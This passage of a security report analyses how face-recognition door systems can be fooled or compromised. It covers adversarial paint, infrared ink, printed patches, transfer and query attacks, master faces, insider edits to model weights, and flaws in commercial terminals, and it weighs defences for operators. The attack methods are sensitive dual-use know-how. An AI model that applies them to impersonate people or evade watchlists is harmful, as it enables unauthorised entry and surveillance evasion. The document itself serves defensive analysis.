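The largest recent test with real people used face paint. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), researchers took 1,120 photos of 20 people with stripes or chevrons painted on their faces, in five poses and at two distances. The lighting was even, and all photos of a person came from the same day. The aim was to evade recognition with one pattern for everybody.

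Ten extractors had an average accuracy of 99.5% on unpainted faces. A random pattern reduced this to 94.9%, and the best calculated pattern reduced it to 80.2%. Calculating the pattern therefore helped, but the extractors still recognised most painted faces. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues had an image generator add the best pattern to photos, average accuracy had fallen to 26.2%, which shows how much a simulation can overstate the effect of a physical attack. However, several participants reported that Face ID no longer unlocked their phones, which may be because it uses a strict threshold.

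Makeup does little against near-infrared cameras, which many access systems use because they work in the dark. In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) painted patches on the skin with an infrared-absorbing ink that is almost invisible to people. They filmed about 350 frames in 35 seconds, with head turns of up to 30 degrees. On average, the four networks tested matched the face to the wrong person in 82.5% of frames, compared with 64.2% for printed glasses from an earlier attack and 45.8% for ink in random places.

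Xie and colleagues don't state how many volunteers took part, and 350 frames from one short video amount to far fewer than 350 independent attempts. The average also overstates the attack's effect, because one network failed in 91% of frames even with random ink, which suggests that almost anything on the face would make it fail. Without that network, the average failure rate was 78% with the optimised ink and 31% with random ink. The attack relied on the networks' scores, not their weights.

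Neither study gives a physical success rate for impersonation. In the digital tests by Xie and colleagues, evasion succeeded about 79% of the time and impersonation 52%. (These are averages from their table. Their text gives 65% for evasion, which is actually the average of the two.)

An attacker can also project the pattern onto a face instead of printing it. In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector* (2025), similarity scores were on average only 14% lower for the projected pattern than for the digital version. A digital score of 0.60 would become 0.52, which still passes a threshold of 0.5. But somebody has to shine a projector at Ben's face while he stands at the door, which would look more suspicious to a guard than glasses.

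### Training on altered faces

Developers can attack their own extractor while they train it. In adversarial training, they calculate a harmful change for each photo and then train on the altered photo with its correct label:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \sum_{(\mathbf{x},y)}\ \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \text{loss}\big(f_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta),\,y\big)$$

**w** stands for the weights and *y* for the person's identity. With an angular-margin loss, the inner search moves the embedding away from the vector of the right identity, and the outer search adjusts the weights to move it back. If the inner search takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as much computing. This training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary photos, because the network has to stop relying on fine details that an attacker could change within the limit.

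Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*, conclude that such extractors resist the attacks they were trained on but remain vulnerable to others. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports that an attack guided by scores still succeeded against hardened face recognition models, but with changes far larger than the usual limits. This suggests that the defence works against changes within those limits. Glasses and paint exceed them because they change a few areas by a lot.

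One of the four networks that Xie and colleagues attacked, LightCNN-Rob, uses a published defence against wearable attacks, so it is more relevant to door access than the others. It resisted the optimised ink better than the ordinary LightCNN did, with the attack working in 71% of frames instead of 83%. It did worse against the printed glasses (79% instead of 55%) and the random ink (50% instead of 29%). Both networks identified every unaltered test photo correctly, so the defence caused no measured loss of accuracy, though the test was too easy to reveal a small one. The optimised ink was calculated against LightCNN-Rob itself, so the attack was adapted to the defended network. One short video is weak evidence, but it gives an operator little reason to rely on this kind of hardening.

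### Filtering the picture

An operator can check or clean the picture first instead of retraining the extractor. A detector is a separate network trained to tell altered faces from ordinary ones. Purification tries to remove the alteration, for example by blurring. Kilany and Mahfouz point out that cleaning every picture also damages the genuine ones and raises the FRR, so some systems clean only the pictures a detector flags. Detectors make errors too, and at a door with 500 entries a day, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean five employees flagged daily.

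An attacker who knows about the filter can account for it when calculating the change to the photo. LowKey, the cloaking tool, already does this with blur by searching for a change that moves the embedding both before and after blurring. In tests by Croft and colleagues, it was one of the attacks that worked almost every time when the face detector matched. Resizing a photo is also a crude filter, but the choice between four resizing methods made little difference to most of the attacks they tested. A filter may work better against attackers who don't know about it, but a developer who tests it only against them will overestimate how well it works.

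### Refusing anything that isn't skin

The antispoofer also catches many adversarial accessories. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a face from recognition, lists detection by antispoofers as a main limit on flat accessories. *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier physical attacks often fail liveness checks. An antispoofer also stopped most of the FIBA masks. In normal use, an antispoofer can wrongly refuse few live people, about 4% in AENet's case.

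Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe 3D-printed coverings with a calculated texture that can fool both the extractor and the antispoofer, though they need special equipment and a precise fit. An attacker who has the antispoofer's weights could also add its "live" score to the quantity the attack maximises, so an operator should guard those weights as carefully as the extractor's. The infrared ink, by contrast, lies on a real, living face. Xie and colleagues tested it only against recognition networks, so it is not known whether an antispoofer would reject it.

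### Asking several extractors

The same change to a face can affect one extractor much more than another. The most effective paint reduced one FaceNet model's accuracy to 48.7%, but a small IResNet's only to 97.2%. A watchlist that raised an alarm when either model found a match would have caught at least 97.2% of the painted faces, but it would also have raised more false alarms, at a rate of up to the sum of the two models' FARs.

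A door should combine the two extractors the other way and open only if both match. Ben then has to fool both with one pair of glasses. Anna also has to pass both, so if each wrongly refuses her 2% of the time, together they refuse her up to 4% of the time. The company also has to store two templates for each person.

A second extractor makes the search harder but doesn't rule it out, because an attacker with both sets of weights can maximise the sum of the two similarities. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that extractors disagree, but they tested them separately and only for evasion, so they didn't measure how well a combination would resist an attacker who had prepared for it.

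### A guarantee, within narrow bounds

All of these defences can fail against a better attack, but a certified bound holds against any attack whose change stays within it. In *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) look for a condition under which no adversarial example exists within a given limit, even for an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The condition is that the extractor is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never moves further than its input. *LipSim* (2023) uses the same property in a network that measures how alike two pictures look. If Ben changes his picture by a total length of *r*, his embedding, before the system scales it to length 1, moves by at most *r*. Some geometry then gives a safe distance. Let **z** be his unscaled embedding, θ its angle to Anna's template and θ<sub>τ</sub> the angle that the threshold allows. No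 change can produce a match as long as

$$r<\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert\,\sin(\theta-\theta_\tau)$$

With a threshold of 60 degrees, the safe distance is 50% of the length of **z** for a stranger at 90 degrees, but only about 2% for Ben, who is at 61 degrees.

In practice, the guarantee covers only very small changes. Suppose **z** has a length of 1 and brightness runs from 0 to 1. The stranger's safe distance of 0.5, spread evenly over 37,632 values, then allows each value to change by less than one unit on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Paik and colleagues found that ordinary training methods give very small bounds. They propose a method that gives larger ones and tested it on proof-of-concept systems. The 1-Lipschitz condition also makes recognition harder, because it forces the extractor to keep similar pictures close together, even when they show two people who look alike and need to be placed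 far apart.

The guarantee does not extend to most wearable changes. Eyeglass frames that cover 6.5% of the picture affect about 2,400 values, and in this example the guarantee would hold only if the frames changed each value by less than three units. Printing a pattern on paper introduces a larger error.

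## Do adversarial faces still work when the attacker has no access to the model?

Ben needs the extractor's weights to calculate which pixels to change, but Anna's employer keeps the only copy on a guarded server. Without the weights, he can prepare his altered face on a surrogate, a similar extractor that he owns, and hope the altered face also works at the door. He can also present faces to the employer's system and learn from its outputs.

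In-house hosting takes away most of the answers, but it can't stop Ben from downloading a surrogate.

### Practising on another extractor

Suppose Ben designs a pair of glasses that brings his face within 35 degrees of a photo of Anna on the surrogate. At the door, the company's extractor places the same face 55 degrees from her template (both figures are made up). The attack has lost 20 degrees between the two models, but the door still opens because the threshold of 0.5 allows 60. An attack that carries over to another model like this is said to transfer. Ben can't know in advance how much an attack will lose, so he keeps adjusting the glasses until he can get no closer on the surrogate, even after he passes its threshold.

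Adversarial faces transfer between models because developers build extractors in much the same way. They train on a few large web collections, with angular-margin losses that reward the same kind of embedding. They also align each face to put the eyes in a standard place, so a pattern on a pair of glasses covers roughly the same pixels in every system.

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* provides some evidence that attacks work better when the surrogate resembles the target model. In one experiment, the researchers used a surrogate to generate faces meant to match photos from FairFace, a dataset with a broad mix of ethnic groups. Averaged over ten variants of the attack, the faces succeeded 89% of the time on the surrogate, 67% on an extractor with the same loss and a related design, and 48% on one with a different loss and a very different design. The extractors also had different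 training data, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered most.

The same researchers measured transfer for the ordinary gradient method, with small changes to existing photos and evasion as the goal:

| Photos | Limit on the total change | Success on the surrogate | Success on another extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.25 | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.75 | 99.8% | 87.6% |
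| FairFace | 0.25 | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| FairFace | 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.3% |

With the larger change, the attack transferred almost completely on Labeled Faces in the Wild and hardly at all on FairFace. The researchers attribute the difference to the training data. More than three quarters of the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild and in a typical public training set are white, compared with fewer than a quarter in FairFace. Two extractors may give similar results for the kinds of face that were common in their training data and different results for the rest. Poor transfer on FairFace isn't a general rule, though, because the generated faces transferred about half the time or more there too. They didn't have to stay close to an existing photo, which probably made them more robust.

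The last row of the table suggests that if an operator trained its extractor on faces quite different from those in the public collections, a public surrogate might be a poor substitute for that extractor. But the operator would need millions of such faces, and would have to run tests to know how much protection they gave.

### Several surrogates at once

A change that Ben tunes on a single extractor may exploit a quirk of that network. To avoid this, he can average over several surrogates and over random variations of the picture:

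$$\max_{\boldsymbol\delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\cos\big(f_j(t(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta)),\,f_j(\mathbf{y})\big)\Big]$$

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>K</sub> are the surrogates, **y** is a photo of Anna, *t* is a random change such as resizing, shifting or blurring the picture, and 𝔼 is the average over those changes. A pattern that works only on one network, at one exact position, gets a low average, so the search discards it. The patterns that remain are more likely to work on an extractor Ben has never tried.

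*Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) uses several surrogates to guide an image generator. For each pair of people, it adjusts a small part of the generator over 65 rounds so that the generator turns a photo of the first person into a realistic face that the surrogates match to the second. Against four extractors that weren't among the surrogates, the faces succeeded 85.9% of the time on average, about 16 percentage points more than an older method based on pixel noise.

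That is a high rate for impersonation without access to the model. But all four extractors are well-known research models, which probably resemble the surrogates more than a company's own network would. The attack also produces a picture, not something Ben can wear. He could upload it or feed it into the software behind a camera, but at a door he would have to hold up a screen or a print in front of the antispoofer.

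### A printed patch on the forehead

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested transfer with a wearable patch. It is a grey, symmetrical pattern on paper that covers the forehead, and the same pattern is meant to let any wearer evade recognition.

Kaznacheev and colleagues built the pattern without using gradients. Their search starts with a blank patch, adds random blurred spots to it, gets similarity scores from an ArcFace extractor, and keeps the spot that lowers the similarity most, then repeats with new spots. They report a total of about 10,000 queries in their summary but about 20,000 in the description of a graph.

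All of those queries went to the surrogate. An attacker who downloads an ArcFace model can query it as many times as they like, and the operator of the target system would have no record of those queries in its logs.

The table shows how often each patch made the system refuse a genuine match, when the researchers added it digitally to photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild:

| What covers the forehead | ArcFace (the surrogate) | FaceNet (unseen) | SphereFace (unseen) |
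|---|---|---|---|
| A plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| The calculated patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The patch did better on FaceNet than on the network it was made for, but most of that success seems to come from FaceNet's weakness when something covers the forehead. A picture of someone else's forehead, which involves no calculation, fooled FaceNet 68% of the time. The calculation added only 18 percentage points on FaceNet, compared with 75 on ArcFace. Three other versions of the patch (in colour, without symmetry, and from a search without restarts) fooled FaceNet 58% to 69% of the time, so they did no better than the forehead picture.

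In the physical test, ten people wore the patch and walked towards a camera, once indoors and once outdoors, for 60 seconds each time. The researchers had added ten photos of each participant to a large public face database, which the system searched for a match. ArcFace identified the participants as someone else in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Kaznacheev and colleagues give no rates for the same people without a patch or with a plain one, so it is hard to say how many of these errors the pattern caused. Ten people is also a small sample, even with many frames of each person.

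The patch could help someone avoid a watchlist, but it is useless for getting through Anna's door, which stays locked to anyone the system doesn't recognise. Kaznacheev and colleagues didn't test impersonation, which is the harder goal, or commercial systems. They concede that a human observer would probably notice the patch.

### Does a secret pipeline help?

Even if Ben finds a good surrogate, he doesn't know which face detector the company uses. In the tests by Croft and colleagues, that was the only unknown, because the attacker had the extractor's weights. The researchers tried the LowKey attack on every combination of seven detectors. Averaged over the 42 combinations in which the attacker used a wrong one, success was still 78%:

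| Detector in the target system | Average success with the other six detectors | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | 44% | 22–67% |
| YOLO | 73% | 47–100% |
| RetinaFace | 74% | 48–100% |
| MTCNN | 77% | 53–100% |
| Centerface | 90% | 83–94% |
| Dlib | 94% | 80–99% |
| MediaPipe | 94% | 84–96% |

Keeping the choice of face detector secret would have helped an operator a lot if it used OpenCV, but hardly at all if it used MediaPipe. YOLO, MTCNN and RetinaFace crop faces in much the same way, so an attacker who guessed any one of them almost always succeeded against the other two.

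Preparing the attack for several detectors at once recovered much of the success lost against OpenCV and raised LowKey's success rate against the other five unmatched detectors to 100%. These results overstate what an attacker could do against an unknown detector, because Croft and colleagues took the detectors used to prepare the attack from the same software library as the targets. The preparation may even have included the detector being tested. A company that wrote its own detector might be better protected than the table suggests.

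These tests concern evasion at a lenient threshold. A real attacker would have to guess both the detector and the extractor, and the resulting losses in attack success might add up. Croft and colleagues leave that combination to future work. For now, keeping the pipeline secret is worthwhile because it costs nothing, but operators should not count on it.

### Learning from scores

If the target system returns similarity scores, Ben can use a score-based attack, in which the scores tell him which changes to his picture help. He then doesn't need a surrogate that resembles the target. The search that Kaznacheev and colleagues ran on their surrogate would work the same way on any service that returns scores.

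The number of queries varies greatly with the method. An older technique tests individual pixel values to estimate their effect. The version that *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* uses for comparison tests 128 values in each of 20,000 rounds, for a total of more than 2.5 million tests.

The main attack in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* needs only 100 similarity scores from the service for each target. The attacker starts with a photo of the target and 100 artificial faces that share a trait the target lacks. If the target is a man, these could be 100 women's faces. The attacker asks the service to compare the man's photo with each of them, and the scores describe where his face lies in relation to theirs. The attacker then uses their own extractor to compute embeddings of the women's faces and combines these according to the scores. A face generator turns the result into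 a portrait of a woman, which the service matches to the man.

A hundred scores can't determine an embedding of 512 numbers, but they don't have to. If the attacker knows *k* of its *d* dimensions, the best approximation has a typical similarity to the original of

$$\sqrt{k/d}=\sqrt{100/512}\approx 0.44$$

which is an angle of about 64 degrees. The public extractors in the study had thresholds between about 0.18 and 0.24, so 0.44 is more than enough. To reach the threshold of 0.5 at Anna's door, the attacker would need 128 faces. At 0.3, about 46 would do.

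The attack is "non-adaptive" because the attacker chooses all 100 faces beforehand. It doesn't produce the pattern that a service can look for in an ordinary score-based attack, which submits thousands of slightly different versions of one picture.

The figure of 100 doesn't include the preparation. The attacker first needs the scores between all pairs of the 100 artificial faces, which is 10,000 scores, or 4,950 if each pair is requested only once. The attacker can reuse these scores for every later target. Without them, the success rate in one test on Amazon's service fell from 94% to 69%.

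The researchers tested the attack on CompareFaces, Amazon's commercial service for comparing two photos. An attempt counted as a success if the service matched the generated face to the target and the face had the chosen trait. The ranges cover different traits and face generators:

| Photos of the targets | Surrogate only, default threshold | With 100 scores, default threshold | With 100 scores, strict threshold |
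|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (500 celebrities) | 22–63% | 92–99% | 9–41% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 24–48% | 67–91% | 0–6% |
| FairFace | 0–0.01% | 71–94% | 2–14% |

The default confidence threshold is 0.8, and Amazon recommends the strict threshold of 0.99 for police work. On Tencent's service, the attack that used scores succeeded 56% to 82% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild. For one trait in the same test, faces made on the surrogate alone did better (92%), so scores don't always help.

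The near-zero rates in the last row are hard to explain. The same kind of attack on the same dataset transferred to public extractors 48% and 67% of the time, yet it almost always failed on Amazon's and Tencent's services. Commercial extractors may differ more from public ones than public ones do from each other. If so, that difference would help protect an operator with its own extractor, but the result for celebrities is a reason not to rely on it.

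This attack supports the case for in-house hosting better than almost any other, because it needs a service that will compare any two photos and return the score. A door does neither. Without that service, Ben has only the surrogate model to work with, and faces made that way matched the celebrities only 1% to 7% of the time at the strict threshold.

The researchers say the obvious defence is to hide the scores, but object that European law may give people a right to an explanation, which systems usually provide through scores. That objection seems weak for a door-entry system, because the company can log the score and disclose it to an employee who complains, without displaying it to everyone who tries to get in. The researchers also discuss adding noise to the scores, which may make recognition less accurate, and raising the threshold. Raising the threshold on an existing extractor refuses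 too many genuine users, but a prototype they trained for a higher threshold cut the attack's successful matches from over 96% to between 3% and 16%.

### Learning from yes and no

Even if the system hides its scores, Ben can still see whether it accepts a face. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, a 2025 paper on general image classifiers, describes how such a decision-based attack works. To apply it to faces, Ben would start with a photo of Anna, which the system accepts, and change it step by step to look more like himself, undoing every step that led to a refusal. If he got far enough, the picture would look like him but still match Anna.

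Each answer gives Ben very little information, because the decision changes only at the edge of the region the system accepts. He can find that edge by repeated halving, as in the template attack by Rahimi and colleagues. At ten queries per direction, comparing 100 directions takes 1,000 queries, and he may have to repeat the comparison many times. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes a way to save queries by using surrogates to find promising directions. An attacker can therefore combine the two routes, using a surrogate to narrow the search and the target's answers to correct it.

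This kind of search would fail at a real door. Ben can't show the antispoofer a slightly altered photo a thousand times, and changes in light and posture would hide the tiny differences he is trying to measure.

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has only 5 to 30 attempts, sees no scores and has no photo of the victim. Many companies build their face login on a commercial service such as Amazon's, and often say so publicly. The attacker can therefore open an account with the same service and do all the learning there, by buying comparisons between public photos for at most $100.

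From the scores, the attacker can calculate how the service positions all those faces relative to one another. The orientation of the resulting map is unknown, but the attack doesn't need it. The attacker then finds the points on the map with the most people within the threshold, generates a face for each point, and tries these "master faces" on the victim's account.

The adversarial faces were 2 to 8 times as likely to match as random strangers' faces at a false accept rate (FAR) of 1 in 10,000, and 1.75 to 9.5 times as likely at 1 in 100,000. The absolute risk for any one person remains low. At a FAR of 1 in 10,000, thirty random strangers have about a 0.3% chance of matching a given person, and even the largest improvement raises that to only about 2.5%. But an attacker who doesn't care whose account it is could try 1,000 accounts and might get into as many as 25.

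The attack depends on the attacker buying the same extractor that the target uses. *Casting the Net!* reports that earlier master faces, made without this access, did no better than random faces against modern systems. A company that trained its own extractor is safe from this version of the attack. A company that runs a vendor's extractor on its own server may not be, if the vendor also sells that extractor as a cloud service.

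### What limits and hidden scores can do

Rate limits make an attack slower and more expensive, but they don't stop an attacker who can wait overnight. Kaznacheev and colleagues list the limits of several commercial services. Microsoft's free tier allowed 20 transactions per minute, so 10,000 queries would take a little over eight hours. Face++ allowed about three per second on its basic commercial plan, which reduces the time to under an hour.

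A lockout is much stronger because it caps the total:

| Control | Attack prepared on a surrogate | Search by scores | Search by yes and no |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public interface | No effect | Stops it, unless someone sells the same model elsewhere | Leaves only attempts at the camera |
| Hidden scores | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Limit on queries per second | No effect | Slows it down | Slows it down |
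| Lockout after a few refusals | Limits how many disguises Ben can try | Ends it early | Ends it early |

According to *Casting the Net!*, a system with a lockout may reset its count of failed attempts after a certain time or after a successful login. In the second case, Anna clears Ben's failed attempts every morning when she logs in at work. If the limit is five, he can make four attempts a day indefinitely without triggering the lockout.

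How a lockout works also depends on whether people identify themselves before the face check. If employees first present a card, the system can block Anna's record after five refusals. If the door compares each face with the whole gallery, Ben hasn't claimed to be anyone, so there is no record to block. The company then has to count refusals at the door and either call a guard or close the door to everyone for a while.

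### Five attempts before the lockout

Suppose Ben's glasses have a 15% chance of working each time he tries them (an assumed figure). If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.15)^5=1-0.85^5\approx 0.56$$

With a lockout after five attempts, the attacker would have a better than even chance of getting in, rising to 80% after two rounds of five.

However, Ben's attempts are probably not independent. He presents the same face and glasses to the same extractor each time, so an attempt that failed once is likely to fail again. When Sharif and colleagues tested printed glasses, two of the six wearer-target pairs never succeeded once the system applied a threshold, and two others always did. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* also reports that attacks on certain face images consistently fail to transfer.

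If instead one attacker in five has glasses that work 75% of the time, and the other four have glasses that never work, the average is still 15% per attempt. But only about 20% of attackers succeed within five attempts, because extra attempts don't help those with useless glasses. If 15% of attackers have glasses that always work and the rest have glasses that never do, the share who succeed within five attempts stays at 15%.

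Ben can make his attempts more independent by bringing five pairs, each prepared on different surrogates. If the terminal displays scores, his chances can improve from one attempt to the next. If the scores stay hidden, an operator who wants a cautious estimate should therefore use the formula for independent attempts and treat the result as closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### A gate, a door and a phone

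At a staffed gate, Ben's lack of access to the model is only a small part of the protection. A guard can ask him to take off his glasses or the patch on his forehead, and will notice if he comes back for a fourth attempt. The generated portraits are useless there because he can't wear them. He could still use an alteration that people can't see, such as infrared-absorbing ink, prepared using a surrogate model. The risk is low if the guard watches faces and not just the light on the gate.

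At an unattended door, query attacks are practically ruled out if the company trained its own extractor, hides the scores and locks after a few refusals. An attacker could still prepare a wearable disguise using surrogate models. None of the three 2025 studies measured how often such a disguise lets someone impersonate another person at a live camera, against an unseen extractor with an antispoofer in front of it, but the known drops in success rate at each step suggest that it would usually fail. Judging by the attacks published so far, a burglar with one chance would be better off stealing a card, though this is less certain if the extractor is a public download.

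A remote phone check is the weakest of the three. Ben is at home, nobody watches him, and he owns the camera. If he can feed a picture directly into the app, the digital success rates are relevant, including the 86% that Ahmadieh and Karimian report. He can also spread his attempts over many accounts so that none of them locks.

In some apps, the attacker can attack the reference photo instead. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, researchers used their own selfies to make profile pictures of visibly different people, some of another gender, and registered them on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They then took the live check with their own faces and received verification badges. Liveness detection didn't stop them because a live person was in front of the camera. The researchers had practised on Amazon's service, which Bumble and Badoo are known to use. The attack also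 worked in part on Tinder, which hasn't confirmed what it uses.

For a phone check, hosting the extractor in-house removes the public copy an attacker could practise on. The operator gains more by taking the reference photo from a passport chip, so that users can't supply their own, and by counting failed attempts per device, across all accounts.

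## What risks does running the system in-house leave or add?

An outsider like Ben has to fool an extractor he has never seen, but Dave, who works for Anna's employer, may have a password to the server. With it, he can copy the weights, export the templates, or add Ben to the gallery as a new employee so that the system accepts Ben's own face.

People can reach a server if they have an account on it, a route to its network or physical access to its hardware. Employees, suppliers and even visitors often have at least one of these.

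### Insiders

An administrator can copy a gallery in seconds because it is so small. A template of 512 numbers at four bytes each takes up 2,048 bytes, so the templates of 1,000 employees take up about 2 megabytes. An extractor with 40 million weights (an assumed figure) takes up 160 megabytes and fits on a USB stick. Copying leaves the originals in place, so nothing appears to be missing. With both files, the administrator can generate portraits of the enrolled people and calculate adversarial examples against the exact extractor the door system uses.

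Enrolment staff usually can't copy the weights, but they can create false records. Suppose a clerk photographs Ben, who doesn't work there, and enrols him as a cleaner who starts on Monday. This attack needs no mask, trigger or poisoned training photo. Improving the extractor or the antispoofer wouldn't prevent it, because the extractor correctly places Ben's face close to his template and the antispoofer correctly detects a live person.

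An administrator can also change the weights and leave the gallery alone. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, cite work by Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, who found that simple changes to a network's weights can make it err only on specific people. A little geometry shows how this is possible. Let **b** be Ben's template on a watchlist, scaled to length 1, and suppose someone alters the end of the extractor *f* so that it outputs

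$$f'(\mathbf{x})=f(\mathbf{x})-\big(f(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{b}\big)\,\mathbf{b}$$

This removes the part of every embedding that points in Ben's direction. A new photo of Ben that had a similarity of 0.80 to his template now has a similarity of exactly 0, so the watchlist never raises an alarm for him. Most other people's embeddings lie almost at right angles to Ben's, so they hardly change, and the usual accuracy test still gives normal results.

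Smith and Ingram judge that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker has access. Insiders have that access by definition, though Smith and Ingram mention them only in passing, as a threat to training data. It is hard to establish how often insiders abuse their access, because a company that catches an administrator with a copy of its gallery has little reason to publicize it, and a company without logs may never find out.

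### Four door terminals on a test network

Ciancaglini, Costoya and colleagues, in *Identified and Authorized*, a 2020 paper from the security company Trend Micro, describe tests of four face recognition terminals that companies install at their entrances. They connected each one to an isolated network, together with its management server if it had one, and looked for ways to abuse it:

| Terminal | Where it compares faces | What the flaws allowed | Fix |
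|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTeco FaceDepot-7B | On the terminal | Adding users, making them administrators, downloading everyone's photo | An update for one of two flaws |
| Hikvision DS-K1T606MF | On the terminal | Reading a new user's details and photo during synchronisation | None reported |
| Telpo TPS980 | On the terminal | Taking over the terminal, switching off the liveness check, copying photos | None reported |
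| Megvii Koala, on-premises version | On the operator's server | Opening the door with nobody in front of the camera | In newer products, according to Megvii |

The ZKTeco terminal identified itself to the server with a token, a secret code sent with every message. Neither side encrypted the messages, so anyone on the network could read the token and send commands as the terminal. A token the researchers captured still worked two weeks later. They used it to register an invented employee with a photo, and all the connected terminals would accept that face after the next synchronisation.

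In the Megvii system, a tablet at the door sent pictures to the operator's server. Someone on the same network could pose as the tablet and send the server a photo of Anna, along with a setting that disabled the liveness check. Trend Micro's *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* notes that such photos are easy to find on social media. An attacker could also bypass face recognition, because the switch that unlocked the door accepted any message on the network without a password. The tablet's power cable also carried its network connection, so someone standing at the door could use it to get onto the network.

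Megvii also sold a version that kept the database in the cloud and encrypted its traffic, so customers who hosted this product in-house got weaker protection. Telpo's cloud service, by contrast, gave a terminal's password to anyone who supplied the serial number from the back of the device, and all terminals on the same customer account shared that password.

Four devices are a small sample, and most of the attacks required access to the internal network or to the terminal itself, but operators tend to assume nobody has that access. The only test of the cameras, and the only attack meant to deceive a neural network, used photos on a phone screen. The photos fooled the ZKTeco terminal when shown on two iPhone models but failed on seven other phones.

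Not all of these flaws have a confirmed fix. According to Trend Micro's *All Vulnerabilities*, the researchers reported the ZKTeco flaws in December 2019, and ZKTeco eventually issued an update for the flaw that exposed the token. For the flaw that let an attacker misuse the token, the entry lists no update and recommends a firewall. Ciancaglini and colleagues write that Megvii fixed the door switch in its August 2020 production. But according to Trend Micro's *Megvii Koala 2.9.1-c3s architectural vulnerability on network relays*, Megvii had stopped making the tested model, and Trend Micro couldn't confirm that newer ones were safe.

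### The same weaknesses from 2014 to 2026

CERT/CC's *Hanvon facial recognition (Face ID) devices do not authenticate commands* (2014) had already warned of a similar flaw in several face terminals. Anyone with network access could change their user records because the devices never checked who sent commands.

Kaspersky (2024), a security company, disclosed 24 flaws in a ZKTeco face recognition terminal that also reads QR codes. The terminal passed the contents of a QR code to its database without checking them, so a code containing database commands could make the terminal treat the holder as the last person it had let in. Other flaws let an attacker steal biometric data, add strangers to the gallery or take full control of the device. Kaspersky didn't know whether ZKTeco had released patches.

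The QR code flaw can unlock a company's door, but its severity score is only 4.6 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *ZKTeco Biometric System* (2024). A company that patches only high-scoring flaws would leave it unfixed. The company might not know that the flaw affects its terminals, since GCVE's *CVE-2023-3938* (2024) lists the same problem in two terminals with the Smartec brand name.

CISA's *Anviz Multiple Products* (2026), an advisory published in April, describes 12 flaws that affect all versions of two Anviz devices and the CrossChex Standard software. One of the devices, the CX7, has a front-facing camera, and anyone on the network can make it take a picture. Both devices unpack an update and run a script from it without verifying where the update came from, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-40066* (2026). CISA knew of no attacks using these flaws, but Anviz had not answered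 its attempts to coordinate a response. Dahua had also not responded to CISA about five flaws in a face recognition access controller, according to iTnews' *Dahua facial recognition access camera vulnerable, says CISA*.

These flaws are a risk the system adds. Kaspersky warns that an attacker who controls a terminal can use it to attack other machines on the company's network. Anna's employer bought the terminal to control who enters the building, but an attacker could use it to get into the payroll system.

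### One extractor behind a thousand doors

Three of the four terminals that Trend Micro tested compare faces on the device, so each unit contains a copy of the extractor. Suppose a vendor has installed its extractor at 1,000 doors, and each terminal has a 0.1% chance per year that somebody steals it or breaks into it and copies the weights (a made-up figure). If these events are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks within a year is

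$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

After three years it is 95%, and one leaked copy exposes the extractor at every door.

The same face recognition algorithm can run on more doors than one terminal brand's sales suggest. In their conference talk *The Fragile Art of Edge Computing*, Lin, Reyes and colleagues at Trend Micro reported that the ZKTeco terminal runs an algorithm from Megvii and the Telpo terminal runs one from ArcSoft. An attacker who wants a good surrogate for the model on one company's door might therefore find it in another manufacturer's device, though the two devices could contain different versions.

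Kaspersky found flaws that let an attacker read any file on the ZKTeco terminal. It warns that this puts biometric data and password hashes at risk. The flaws would presumably also expose the extractor's weights if the terminal stores them unencrypted.

Encrypting the model's weights on disk makes them harder to steal, but the device has to decrypt them to run the model. Smith and Ingram describe an attack called Hermes, in which someone with physical access to a graphics processor records the unencrypted traffic between it and the rest of the computer, then uses that traffic to reconstruct the whole neural network. This attack is more plausible against a server in a shared data centre, or a device the attacker has bought, than against a wall-mounted terminal that is kept under watch.

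Sending pictures to a central server, as the Megvii tablet does, keeps the weights out of the terminals. The pictures then cross the network, so this design is an improvement only if the operator encrypts the connection and the server can verify which device sent them.

### Nine million faces and 170 million documents

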